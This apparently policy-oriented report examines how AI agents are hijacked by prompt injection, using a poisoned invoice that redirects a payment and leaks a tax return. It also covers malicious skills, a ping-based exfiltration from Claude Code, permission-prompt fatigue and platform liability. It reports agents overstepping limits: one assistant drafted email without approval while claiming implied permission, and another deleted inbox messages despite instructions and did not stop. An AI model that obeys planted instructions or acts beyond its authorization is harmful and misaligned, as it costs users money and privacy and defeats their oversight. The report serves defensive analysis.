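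VirusTotal's performance also depends heavily on which malicious skills a test includes. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the internet and created 3,214 more to cover a wider range of attacks. VirusTotal's detection rate differed by up to 66 percentage points between sets of samples. It was among the best of the 12 tools tested on the skills collected from the internet, but 81% of those came from two accounts and most belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency. Antivirus engines are well suited to catching repeated attacks like these. The best specialized detector caught 98.4% of attacks that hid malicious code in a skill but did much worse on attacks written as instructions.

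### When a warning is justified

SkillSpector's warnings on clean skills aren't necessarily mistakes. One such skill uses a person's existing login to copy her meeting notes to her computer. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score, 100, because it handles sensitive information, but its description is open about what it does, and users install it for that purpose. Another skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw developer. ClawHub marked it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description did not make clear. Reviewers therefore have to compare what a skill does with its description.

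More context can resolve many warnings. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners all checked, 8,402 received a warning from at least one, but only 33 from all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged serious concerns and compared each skill with the software project it came from. For example, a skill that runs commands on a server looks less alarming if it belongs to an established project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still seemed suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill. However, it relied on a language model that was given only part of each project, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a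 malicious skill. It also excluded ClawHub's skills because they had no GitHub project to compare them with.

Human reviewers could resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions to major marketplaces rose to over 500. If one marketplace received 500 skills a day and marked 38% as suspicious, as ClawHub did, spending 20 minutes on each suspicious skill would take about 63 hours a day, or eight full-time reviewers. Apple could easily afford this, but it would be a large expense for an open-source project.

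### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.1% to 17%. The highest, cited by Unit 42, comes from Bitdefender's analysis of skills published in OpenClaw's first few weeks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest, based on two large indexes of skills, neither of which included ClawHub. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports an even lower share across three marketplaces.

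| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, early February | Early OpenClaw skills | Not stated as a count | About 17% |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, spring | 150,108 from seven marketplaces | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 from two indexes | 157 | 0.16% |
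| Etteib and colleagues, June | About 134,000 from three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% |

The figures differ partly because the studies covered different times and places. The two highest come from ClawHub during a wave of attacks, before it scanned new skills. The larger studies include many skills that developers had posted on GitHub for their own projects. Within the study by Wang and colleagues, the share on ClawHub was about 0.6%, more than twice the overall figure.

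The share of skills counted as bad also depends on the definition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical security issue in 13.4% of the ClawHub skills they examined, seven times the share they confirmed as malicious. They didn't have time to review every warning by hand, so some of the difference may be malicious skills they never confirmed. The rest could be careless work or risky features with legitimate uses.

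Liu and colleagues set an especially demanding standard for counting a skill as malicious. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in sandboxes with fake passwords and watched for signs such as a skill sending the passwords to an outside server. This left 762 skills, and two researchers had to agree that a skill was malicious before counting it. The 157 they confirmed are convincing cases, but each test run lasted at most a minute, so the method could miss attacks that take longer to begin. When the researchers checked a tenth of the rejected candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, they missed about 80 among the rejected candidates.

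The first search could have missed many more malicious skills. Wang and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' tool on 100 known malicious skills and found that it caught only nine, while their own tool caught 92. This result is a good reason to treat 0.16% as a minimum, but multiplying the 157 by 11 wouldn't give a reliable total, because these known attacks may differ from those in the two indexes.

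A few busy attackers can also change the percentage considerably. One was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The companies behind the highest estimates sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming results, but an early wave of attacks could have produced similar numbers without exaggeration.

The designer's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how often people install each skill, which none of these percentages takes into account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues among the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh, which suggests that she would be safer with popular skills. However, they warn that attackers can inflate download counts.

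The share of ClawHub skills flagged as malicious fell from 11.9% in Koi's audit to about 0.3% in ClawHub's own verdicts in May. Scanning may have contributed, but these figures can't isolate its effect because they come from different methods and the number of skills also grew more than twentyfold.

### What surrounds the review

A malicious phone app that gets past store review still runs in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do. Agent skills often run with all the rights of the user who installed them, so a reviewer's mistake can do much more harm. An agent maker that relied on store review alone would copy only part of what protects a phone.

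How a store distributes skills also matters. ClawHub hosts the copies that people install, but Skills.sh only directs users to GitHub. If a developer changes an account name or abandons a project, somebody else may be able to take over the old address and put a different skill there. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that were vulnerable to this, including one with more than 2,000 downloads. They recommended that the marketplaces host the skills themselves.

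Reviewing skills before an agent follows them is still especially important because some other defenses don't suit them. CaMeL, for example, keeps outsiders' text away from the planning model, but Etteib and colleagues point out that this can't work for a skill, whose purpose is to instruct that model. A malicious sentence in a skill has the same authority as the many legitimate instructions around it.

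### The invoice never enters a store

Liu and colleagues found a skill called "email" that secretly copied every message to an attacker. If the designer had installed it, the attacker could have received her tax return the next time she sent it to her accountant. A store could have caught the copying by running the skill before release and comparing its behavior with its description.

A store's review can't catch the hidden paragraph in the printing company's invoice, because the invoice goes straight to the designer's mailbox, perhaps minutes after the attacker wrote it. Her assistant reads the invoice as part of its ordinary work, so the paragraph would reach the model even if she had no extensions or only ones that had passed a perfect review.

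Even a harmless extension could deliver it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills bring in third-party content, such as web pages and social media posts. A skill that extracts the text of invoices could work as intended and still pass the white letters to the model along with the rest.

A store can reduce the danger by rejecting extensions that ask for more access than they need. SkillSpector flagged 9,641 skills on ClawHub for this. If the designer's invoice reader also asked for permission to send email, a reviewer could reject it. But her assistant can send email without any extension, because she gave it that permission herself.

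## Permission prompts and human approval

When the designer set up her assistant, she gave it permission to send email and make payments. The assistant could also ask her again before each message or payment. Operating systems and browsers have asked users questions like this for years, even after taking over most of the other work of protecting them. People approved many requests without reading them, but they heeded some browser warnings most of the time.

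### User Account Control

Before Windows Vista, most home users worked with administrator rights, so any program they started could change the whole system. Vista, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC), which started programs with ordinary rights even when an administrator ran them. If a program needed administrator rights, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to allow or refuse. The prompt appeared on a separate desktop that ordinary programs couldn't reach, so malware couldn't click the button.

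Users soon complained about the number of prompts. In 2008 Microsoft reported that users approved about nine in ten, and its engineers worried that many were answering out of habit. Windows 7, released the next year, by default no longer showed prompts when users changed most Windows settings themselves. UAC also left a large gap because a program with ordinary rights could read the user's tax return without triggering a prompt.

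### What Android users noticed

Android's early prompts covered personal data. Developers chose from a list of permissions (134 in Android 2.2), and the phone showed an app's requests on the last page before installation. The user could accept them all or cancel the installation.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether these prompts worked. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. Each respondent saw three permission warnings and answered a multiple-choice question about what each would let an app do. The following month the researchers watched 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area install apps on their own phones.

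In both the survey and the laboratory study, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation, though in the laboratory that was only about four people. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three questions correctly.

The prompts helped some users. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority might protect everyone else by complaining in an app's reviews. An agent's prompts don't offer that protection because only the designer sees the question about her invoice, whereas thousands of people install the same app.

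### When people heeded browser warnings

Laboratory studies had also suggested that people ignore browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to them in ordinary use, using Chrome and Firefox usage reports that covered 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013.

People continued past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the browser couldn't confirm that it had reached the genuine site, they continued past 33.0% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

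Accuracy probably explains part of the difference. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many connection warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. Chrome let people past a connection warning with one click and warned them again on every visit, while Firefox required three clicks but remembered the choice by default, so its users saw fewer repeats. Akhawe and Felt found evidence that people paid less attention to warnings they saw often. Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

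Most agent prompts are like Android's permission prompts, which appear whenever an app requests access, whether or not there is evidence of danger. Browser malware warnings appear only when there is such evidence, so Android's record is a better guide to agent prompts.

### Fewer prompts and safer defaults

Platforms gradually asked fewer and better-timed questions. Starting with Android 6 in 2015, apps requested sensitive permissions when they first needed them, and users could refuse a permission and still use the app. A location request makes more sense just after someone taps "find restaurants near me." Android 11 let users grant some permissions for a single use and withdrew permissions from apps they had stopped opening.

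Newer versions of Android can avoid the permission prompt altogether. When someone wants to send a photo, the system displays her photos and gives the app only the one she picks, so picking the photo also grants permission.

Microsoft went further with Office macros, small programs inside documents that criminals had long used to install malware. Office opened files from the internet with macros turned off but displayed a yellow bar with a button to enable them, so attackers wrote documents that told the reader to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet. Someone who needs a macro now has to save the file, open its properties and unblock it there, unless an administrator has already approved the source. Microsoft paused the change that July after complaints, then resumed it within weeks.

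The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros in email fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as they moved to other formats such as disk images and shortcut files. Much of the fall came before most users had the new default, so attackers had probably started preparing for it. The change removed a risky decision for people who didn't need macros and left a slower way to run them for those who did. An assistant's maker could protect the designer's tax returns in the same way, by blocking the assistant from sending them to any new address unless she changes a setting outside the conversation.

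### What agents ask about

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation in three situations, which Parker describes:

1. Before opening certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. Chrome checks the address against a fixed list.
2. Before signing in to a site through Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
3. Before completing a purchase or payment, sending a message, or doing something else with serious consequences. Chrome either asks for permission or has the user carry out the last step herself.

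These confirmations supplement Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites the agent can use. Ordinary software can enforce the first two rules, because it only has to check a list or detect a request for a password. The third is harder to enforce, because Chrome must recognize that a click will buy or send something. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" at such moments, and that Google is still working on unusual cases. If the designer used this agent with her webmail, Chrome should ask her before the agent sends the email containing her tax return, but only if Chrome recognizes what the "Send" button does.

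Other products vary widely in when they ask for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered. Its agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, had no such settings and could open Gmail without asking. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval," and said that the user's request had implied permission.

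The harness has to enforce a rule like this, because an instruction to the model is only text, which the model may not follow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

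Even enforced prompts can miss an action or come too late. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked before running many commands that could send data but ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. Hidden instructions led the agent to put secrets into the address it pinged, and the attacker received them when the computer looked up that address. In three other cases, which Anthropic has since fixed, an attacker's code could run before Claude Code had finished asking whether the user trusted the folder it came from.

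### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99 of 100 were harmless.

A better test is whether people notice a harmful request. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of a real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

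The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. In an older laboratory study of browser warnings, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers refused less often as sessions went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

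Other evidence also points to fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Poor user review contributed to 105 of these, in most cases because people had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

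Programmers who review agents' work over several months also seem to become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise. The agents may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

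### People outside the software industry

The designer is more like Yan's participants, 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

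| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when a model chose the questions | Approved when users' own rules led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

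The rules protected people less than expected because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. The last column exaggerates the effect, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the question. But the rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action. This comparison is weaker because Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment. The study also had no real stakes, and some participants may have welcomed the call to the airport. Still, many people let an assistant read private messages it didn't need, despite clear descriptions.

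### Frequent prompts or long unsupervised stretches

If *a* is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt and *c* is the share of those that the user refuses, then

share of harmful actions stopped by prompts = *a* × *c*

An agent that asks about every action has an *a* of 1. With the 5% refusal rate that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, its user would stop 5% of harmful actions. Suppose another agent asks only about payments and outgoing files, which account for half of all harmful actions, and its user keeps the testers' early refusal rate of 17%. That user would stop 0.5 × 17%, or 8.5%, of harmful actions. Asking less often would then protect the user better, but nobody would review the other half of the harmful actions.

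People don't necessarily pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's study, the people who saw 10 prompts approved slightly more unrequested actions than those who saw 18. Both groups saw few prompts, and people who answer hundreds a week might benefit more from a reduction.

Claude Code has steadily reduced how often it asks for permission, and its sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. The longest unsupervised runs exceeded 40 minutes by early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting works for a programmer who sees the agent going wrong and can restore an earlier version of the code, but it doesn't help the designer once the agent has sent an email.

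In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated reviewer called auto mode the default in Claude Code. It checks proposed actions against the user's messages and, like Chrome's critic, doesn't see the web pages the agent has read. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorized, auto mode missed 17%. In those misses, it often identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it interrupts work much less than human approval would.

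Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high. Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an AI reviewer whose decisions users can hardly see or control. A setting that always requires approval for particular actions, regardless of the reviewer's decision, would partly address this objection.

### The right name and the wrong account number

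Suppose the designer's assistant asks for her approval before every payment. An invoice arrives with the printing company's name and the usual $240, but the account number belongs to an attacker. The assistant asks, "Pay the printing company $240?" She ordered the printing and the price is right, so she approves.

Adding the account number to the prompt would make it more accurate but wouldn't help her much. Few people remember a supplier's account number, so she would have to find an old invoice and compare the digits. If the harness compared them instead, the prompt could show her that her last six payments went to a different account. That evidence would make the prompt more like a browser's malware warning than a routine request.

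She might still approve the payment if the invoice includes a note about a change of bank, so it is safer to hold the payment until she has called the printing company. Her bank may also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, as banks in Britain and, since October 2025, the euro area do before many transfers. This would expose an attacker who uses an account in another name, but not one who has opened an account under a name close to the company's.

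A permission prompt works better for the tax return. If the designer sees that her assistant is about to send `tax-return-2025.pdf` to a printing company, she will know something is wrong without checking any records.

### Confirmation outside the agent's reach

That prompt helps only if it describes the real action. If the assistant writes the description itself, a hijacked assistant could ask for permission to "send the supplier a payment confirmation" and attach the tax return. Software outside the model should therefore take the details from the action itself. Many European banks already confirm online payments in roughly this way:

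1. The bank receives a payment request and reads the amount and payee from it.
2. It displays both in an app on the customer's phone.
3. The customer approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the app returns a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.
4. If anyone changes either of them afterward, the code no longer works and the bank refuses the payment.

If the assistant requested $940, the designer would see that amount. She might not know the correct amount without opening the invoice, but the assistant couldn't show her $240 and charge $940. ChatGPT Wallet's face or fingerprint check serves a similar purpose for purchases.

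The assistant must also be unable to answer the approval prompt itself. If a bank emails a confirmation code, an assistant that can read the user's inbox can enter the code. An assistant that controls the whole desktop could click "Allow" in an ordinary window. Windows addressed this problem by putting User Account Control (UAC) prompts on a separate desktop. Asking for approval on a second device is safer, provided the assistant can't read that device's messages.

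Email could have a similar safeguard. The designer's mail provider could hold any message that carries a file to a new recipient, then show her the address and attachment on her phone. This check matters more for the tax return than for most agent actions, because nobody can undo a disclosure. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* recommend deciding in advance which actions must never become routine. They suggest always requiring approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world, and letting an agent do reversible work in a sandbox without asking.

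### Protection or an excuse

If users approve 97% of an agent's permission prompts, its maker has little reason to expect one more prompt to stop an attack. The prompt still creates a record that the user agreed. If a designer approves a payment to the wrong account, the maker can point to her click, even though its software had her old invoices and could have compared the account numbers. Whether the click makes her legally responsible for the loss is a separate question.

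Some evidence supports this charge. Participants in Yan's study reported a high degree of control under all three designs, including the one that let most unrequested actions through. Michael and Roesner also conclude that frequent prompts can give an appearance of control while products reduce the control people actually have.

The charge is much weaker against prompts that ask for something only the user knows. The designer knows whether she ordered any printing and whether she wants a stranger to have her tax return. Claude Code's users seem to think harder about questions like these, since they reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but users must consider what a plan would do to judge its quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners,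 also found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it.

The designer also doesn't need to approve every invoice. If 18 of her 20 monthly invoices are routine enough for her assistant to pay without asking, she has time to spend ten minutes on each of the other two and call the supplier.

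## Who should pay: the case for and against platform liability

Some hijackings will succeed whatever defenses an agent has, and somebody will bear the loss. If the designer's assistant sends $940 to a criminal, the loss could fall on her, the company behind the assistant, or another business involved. Who pays also affects how many hijackings happen, because a company that pays for them has more reason to prevent them.

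### Who the platform is

One company supplied a PC's operating system and could change it, but an agent may have several suppliers. OpenAI provides both the model and the harness for Dots, while someone who runs OpenClaw may combine one company's model with an open-source harness and a stranger's extensions. A business may also set up an agent for its staff or customers, which makes it the deployer. Each of these parties would see a different part of the attack on the designer.

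| Party | What it can see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text its model receives, including the white letters | It can train the model to ignore them, but another company's harness may carry out the actions |
| Harness operator | Her request, the invoice, each proposed action and her past payments | The email with the tax return and the $940 payment |
| Operating system or browser | Files and connections on her laptop, but nothing that happens on the assistant's own servers | Access to the folder, if the assistant runs on the laptop |
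| Extension author | The invoice, if the extension extracts its text | It could leave out text that a person can't see |
| Deploying business | The tools and data it has connected, and any logs it keeps | It could withhold the tax folder or require approval for new payees |
| Mail provider | The incoming invoice and the outgoing email | It could filter the first or hold the second |

The harness operator has the best view of an attack because only the harness handles the request, the invoice and the resulting actions together. A company that runs the harness on its own servers can examine an attack and change the code the same day. An open-source project that only writes the harness can add a check to its next version, but it doesn't see the invoice and can't make anyone update. For questions of liability, the company that operates the harness is therefore the closest equivalent of the PC's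 platform.

### Proposals for dividing the work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It expects developers to defend their models against prompt injection and deployers to provide sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. Merchants and websites may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant, and the forum notes that broader permissions increase the possible damage.

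The forum lists harness makers as a separate group but gives them no specific duties in this division, even though it later describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement. This leaves a gap in responsibility at the harness, where someone could most easily stop the designer's loss.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced a more detailed division of responsibilities. To limit an agent's access, agent developers would tie permissions to the current task and check each tool call before it runs. Deployers would decide which actions need fresh authorization, and cloud companies would supply isolated environments. Whoever controls the product would have to enforce the isolation. That would be the model developer if it sells the finished agent, and otherwise the deployer and the cloud company.

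Singapore's division of work fits the invoice example better because it assigns the duty to whoever controls the product, and it asks less of users. However, both approaches only divide the work, and neither settles who reimburses the designer if somebody fails to do it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) comes closer to an answer by proposing that the agent's provider be responsible for actions outside the scope the user authorized and for failing to keep required logs. Account holders would be responsible for misusing an agent or knowingly overriding required warnings. The designer did neither, so the provider would be responsible for the loss of her tax return. Responsibility for the $940 is less clear, because she did authorize the assistant to pay her bills.

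### The economic argument

The usual case for platform liability comes from the economics of accidents. It has five steps:

1. The law should keep the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them as low as possible.
2. People and companies take too little care when someone else bears the loss.
3. Users and platforms can't solve this by bargaining, because users can't judge an agent's security and negotiating with each of them would cost too much.
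4. The platform can prevent losses from hijacking more cheaply than anyone else.
5. Therefore the platform should pay for them.

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party might be the injurer, the victim or somebody else. Calabresi and Hirschoff later used this idea to build a test for strict liability, under which a party pays for a loss even if it was not at fault.

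Liability rules can have aims other than minimizing total cost. Some might think a company should compensate the people its product harms even if this prevents no accidents, or that adults should bear the results of risks they chose. Calabresi treated justice as a limit on what the law may do to reduce costs, although the judge and scholar Posner (2005) complains in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi never specified this limit clearly.

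For the third step, *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, uses an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers might offer $1,500, the average value, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Soon only bad cars are for sale, at around $1,000. Software has the same problem because buyers won't pay extra for security they can't verify. For agents, published attack success rates help a little, but they vary so much between tests that the designer could hardly use them to choose an assistant.

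The fourth step is a claim about costs that may hold for some kinds of loss but not others. Calabresi's rule also works best when one party could have prevented the accident alone. If the cheapest protection requires care from both the platform and the user, making one pay for everything removes the other's reason to be careful.

### Cash machines and customers' computers

Anderson and Moore's best-known evidence for the second step comes from banking. When an American customer disputed a card transaction, the bank generally had to refund it or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure, so a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Despite this advantage, the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that their staff became careless because they knew nobody would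 take complaints seriously.

*Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) describes a similar problem in the Netherlands, where banks could also pass fraud losses to customers. Comparing so few countries can't rule out other causes, such as differences in criminals or technology, but the explanation is plausible and applies to agents. If the designer complains, her assistant's maker can produce an accurate log showing that her assistant sent the tax return using permissions she granted. If the company can end the matter there, it has little reason to find out why the assistant sent it.

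Banks later took on more of the work of protecting customers' devices, which they could have left to the customers. After US regulators called for stronger logins in 2005, some banks displayed a picture the customer had chosen, to show that the website was genuine. Within a year researchers had demonstrated a way around this, and studies found that people logged in even when the picture was missing. Criminals then used malware that acted after the customer had logged in. Some courts made banks bear losses when their security fell short of a reasonable commercial standard. Banks began to recognize customers' devices and to confirm payments through a separate channel. As attacks moved to phones, banks added protections to their apps. Since 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams.

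This history suggests that companies extend their defenses to equipment they don't own when they have to pay for what happens on it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because new regulations and attacks arrived at the same time. The pictures also show that a company under pressure may buy a defense that doesn't work. Payment companies now face the question of liability again with agents, and in April 2026 American Express committed to covering certain purchases agents make.

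### A million users

Suppose an assistant has one million users, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $2,000 to a hijacking. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $2 million a year

The platform can halve the risk by spending $500,000 a year, for example on comparing account numbers with those on earlier invoices. Users can also halve it by each spending $5 worth of time a year on checks. The last row of the table assumes that each precaution halves the risk the other leaves.

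| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| The platform | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Every user | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Both | $5.5 million | $500,000 | $6 million |

The platform is the cheapest cost avoider here, meaning the party that can prevent the losses at the lowest cost. Making users pay for the losses wouldn't even make them careful, because each would have to spend $5 to cut an expected loss from $2 to $1. This is what we would expect from Herley's argument about security advice.

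Suppose a fix costs 50 cents per user and saves each user $1. Users would pay for it if they could see that it worked. Because they can't, a platform that bears none of the losses may earn nothing from the fix and leave it out.

Negligence and strict liability would both get the fix built. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than it should have. Judge Learned Hand expressed this in the 1940s as a formula, which Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of the economics of liability. A party is negligent if

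*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the right side should be the reduction in expected losses. Here the fix costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million of losses, so a platform that leaves it out is negligent.

The fix still leaves $1 million in losses a year. Under negligence, users bear those losses because the platform has done all it should. Under strict liability, the platform bears them and can recover the money by charging each user another $1 a year. The average cost per user is the same either way, but under negligence about 500 people a year lose $2,000 each.

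### Unlimited spending and missing fixes

Now suppose 10,000 of the users remove their spending limits, so that a hijacking would cost each of them $50,000. If the platform hasn't built the fix, about ten of them are hijacked each year and lose $500,000 in total. With the limits in place, they would have lost $20,000. If keeping a limit costs each user $5 a year in inconvenience, keeping all 10,000 limits would prevent $480,000 of losses a year at a cost of $50,000.

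These users can avoid the additional loss at the lowest cost. If the platform had to cover that loss, each of them would save $5 by removing their payment limit, and the average cost per user would rise by 48 cents. But the platform could impose a limit on everyone. Whether this is better depends on how many users have a good reason to make large payments, and users know their own reasons better than the platform does.

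If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, the platform isn't negligent, because there was no worthwhile precaution for it to take, and users bear the whole $2 million. Strict liability would move this cost to the platform without preventing any hijackings at first. It could still help in three ways. The platform would have a reason to look for a fix, because one that halved the risk would save it $1 million a year, before the cost of the fix. The platform would also spread the losses by charging each user $2 more, instead of leaving one in a thousand to lose $2,000. And it might withdraw features that cause losses greater than their value.

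Schäfer and Schönenberger illustrate this last effect with an activity worth 100 to the person doing it. Proper care costs 80, and the activity still causes 30 of harm to others. Under a negligence rule, the person takes proper care and gains 20, but society loses 10. Under strict liability, the person would stop, because they would also have to pay for the harm. With AI agents, the victim is often also a customer, who might stop using a dangerous feature herself, but only if she knows how dangerous it is.

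### Strict liability for the platform

Strict liability suits a technology whose best defenses are still uncertain. A court only has to establish that a hijacking caused the loss and how large the loss was, without deciding whether the harness should have used CaMeL, a classifier or a different sandbox. The platform, which knows its product far better than a judge does, decides which precautions are worth taking.

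The rule would also apply to competitors. Eric Lawrence writes on text/plain that AI companies are racing to build more powerful agents because each fears losing to a less cautious rival. A company that adds a safeguard on its own may lose customers who find it inconvenient. If every company has to pay for the losses when its agents are hijacked, the less cautious company has higher costs too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who expect liability to lead developers to design safer products for similar reasons.

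The main weakness is that a platform pays only for losses that people discover and can trace to it. The designer may never learn where a thief got her tax return. If the platform pays a share *q* of the losses, it gains from building the fix only if

$500,000 < *q* × $1 million

so it must expect to pay for more than half of them. If victims recover only a quarter, the fix saves the platform $250,000 and costs twice that. A court could in principle correct this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, in this case four, but nobody knows what *q* is for agents. Rules that require platforms to keep logs and tell users about suspected hijackings may therefore matter as much as the liability rule itself.

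The harm from stolen information is harder to value than a $940 payment, because a stolen tax return might lead to nothing or to years of identity theft. If compensation covers only the losses the designer can prove, the platform will invest too little in protecting her files compared with her money.

### Negligence with a safe harbor

Under another proposal, a platform would pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Following a published list of practices would count as reasonable care, a protection called a safe harbor. The list might require the platform to provide only the tools a task needs, hold the first payment to a new account, keep logs, and fix reported flaws promptly.

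This gives companies a clear target and avoids asking a jury to design a harness years after the event. A small company can work through a list more easily than it can prepare for an unpredictable lawsuit. Posner also cites research finding that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. He criticizes Calabresi for asserting without data that replacing fault with automatic compensation made workplaces safer, since the change may have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

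However, a company protected by a list has little reason to do more than the list requires. If the list omits the $500,000 fix in the example, the platform can skip it, and users lose $2 million a year. Lists also go out of date quickly. Attack success rates against leading models have changed greatly within months. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect a major international standard for managing AI to change only about every five years. One agent standard is updated quarterly, but the company behind it employs Trout and two co-authors.

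Trout and colleagues warn against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification. A narrower safe harbor could expire unless someone renews its list of precautions, or protect a company only against claims about those precautions. Either would preserve some of the legal certainty without excusing a platform that ignores an attack it knows about.

### Liability for the deploying business

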